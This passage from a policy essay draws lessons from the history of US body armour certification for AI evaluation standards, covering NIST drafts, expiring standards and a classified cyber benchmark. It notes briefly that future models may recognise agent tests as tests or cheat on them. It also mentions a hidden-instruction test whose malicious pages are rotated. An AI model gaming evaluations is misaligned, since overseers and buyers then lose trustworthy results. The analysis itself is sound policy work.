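The next full version, in July 2008, required laboratories to age soft vests by tumbling them for ten days in hot, humid air before shooting them. Laboratory ageing is an imperfect substitute for real wear. When NIJ artificially aged vests of the type that had failed in Forest Hills, no bullet went through any of them.

| Year | Main change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 44 mm limit on dents, wet tests | Goat experiments, and the discovery that water weakened a common material |
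| 1985 | Shots at an angle of 30 degrees | Research showing that angled bullets could get through some woven vests more easily |
| 2005 | Evidence that a vest will last | The Zylon failures |
| 2008 | Ageing before the test | The Zylon failures |
| 2023 | More rifle threats, better tests for women's vests | Changes in weapons, and experience with the 2008 tests |

Research led to the corrections of 1978 and 1985 before anyone had reported a death that they would have prevented. A standards body that looks for weaknesses can find some without waiting for an injury. The ageing test arrived five years after the Forest Hills shooting, and the next full version took another 15. An AI standard that relied on revisions this slow would miss many generations of models.

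Certification was also weak because NIJ did not inspect or retest vests on sale, as the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1992. Samples of some certified models had failed retests, and in some cases they differed from the vests that had originally passed. An AI developer can change its product much more easily than a vest maker can, so someone should check that customers are getting the version that passed.

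The same report describes critics who thought the standard was too strict. No officer had died from a shot that their vest was supposed to stop, even though many wore vests that had not passed the test. That record was good evidence about the vests of the 1980s, but not about a fibre that those vests did not contain.

### Standardise now or wait?

One reason to set standards now is that they often lag behind the deployment of AI, as Lane notes. Lane cites NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, which lists testing among the topics that urgently need standards. Buyers already have to choose between models, and without a common test, each developer can pick one that makes its product look good.

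The 1972 armour standard gave the bullet speeds, for which there was good evidence, and left the dent limit blank. An AI standard could likewise settle how to report a model's version, settings and error bars while leaving harder questions open. This approach offers an answer to the usual objection that an early standard can fix a bad measure in place, as the history of the 44 mm limit suggests.

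Others would wait because the science is immature. NIST takes this position on technical detail in its outline for the testing draft, and Smith says consistent standards for valid and reproducible benchmark results are still at an early stage. A committee that standardised today's agent tests might well choose tests that next year's models can recognise as tests or cheat on.

However, organisations don't always wait for a finished standard, and some have already built on NIST's unfinished benchmark guideline. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that voluntary NIST publications on computer security have become mandatory for companies through federal contracts. Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence. The Army, for example, never finished its tests with more powerful handguns. A decision to wait for better AI tests should therefore include a budget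 for developing them.

NIST's drafts mostly standardise procedures and reporting but not pass levels. Its benchmark guideline sets no minimum score, and its TEVV-Athlon framework offers an alternative to what ANSI calls "one-size-fits-all tests". Leaving pass levels open makes sense for general-purpose models, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the use.

The objection to a standard with no pass level is that somebody still has to decide what is good enough. A developer could follow every procedure, publish a terrible result and release the model anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the disputes about body armour could not be resolved until NIJ stated the acceptable risks in numbers. It is probably best for regulators to set pass levels for particular uses where they understand the harm. Utah could set one for AI prescriptions of acne cream, for example, without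 deciding how safe a chatbot must be in general.

Another option is a provisional standard with an expiry date. ISO's publicly available specification is one form of this. It lasts for up to three years, and the committee can extend it once for up to three more. After that it must become another kind of document or lapse. NIJ's 2005 requirements had no fixed end date, but a vest could lose its status as soon as the evidence for it failed. NIST's outline contains a good argument for expiry. It describes evaluation results as time-bound and notes that the problem is worse for AI because both the systems and their surroundings can change.

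Expiry dates also have drawbacks. Companies find it hard to plan around rules that may expire, and a busy committee may renew the old text without reviewing it. The 44 mm limit stayed in place through repeated revisions. Renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as incident reports or a comparison of the developer's forecasts with real failure rates.

The parts of a standard also need different lifetimes. In its draft of the latest armour standard, the National Institute of Justice (2018) moved the list of bullets into a separate document so that it could also apply to other protective equipment. With separate documents, a standards body can also update the threats without rewriting the test method. For the hidden-instruction test, the method might last five years, while the evaluators replace the malicious pages every six months. A pass level for agents that can make payments might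 lapse after one year unless the regulator publishes evidence that it still works.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The US government has also tried a much faster way of setting standards. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other advanced cyber tasks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

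The order also called for a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. NIST has only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

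On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary AI testing framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

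The agencies finished in two months what might have taken a consensus committee three years, and they can change the benchmark whenever models improve. But they released no public draft and held no ballot, so nobody outside the process could object to a bad test before it came into use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement in October, arguing that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is less clear. Three departments develop the benchmarking process, and the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both. If it means both, the criticism is right. Otherwise, the government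 could answer much of the criticism by publishing who does the other task.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do for cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

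This would be a clear improvement, but the assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The research centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor who called the benchmark poor would be criticising an important customer. The government could reduce this problem by letting a body outside the department choose the assessors and receive their reports.

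Secrecy has benefits beyond keeping test questions out of training data. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA could help attackers and might reveal what the agency knows about weaknesses in particular systems. Developers will also share an unreleased model more readily if the government protects their trade secrets.

Most of these reasons justify hiding only the tasks and some of the results. NIST hides the data for its AI Technology Evaluation but publishes the number of trials. The NSA could publish the number of tasks, the scoring method, who checked the answers and how often repeating the test leads to a different decision.

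Those details matter near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark had 200 tasks and covered any model that solved at least half of them. A model with a 53% chance of solving each task would have about an 18% chance of falling short in a single run. If it did, the government and its partners would lose their early warning, whereas a participating developer would lose at most a month or so if a harmless model were wrongly covered. A low threshold would therefore make sense, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has chosen one.

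Secrecy also makes inherited mistakes harder to find. The Office of Technology Assessment could investigate the 44 mm limit because the Army's reports still existed and the people involved were willing to talk. The officials who set the cyber threshold should write down their reasons and evidence, even if the file stays classified. Otherwise their successors may have to defend the threshold without knowing why it was chosen.
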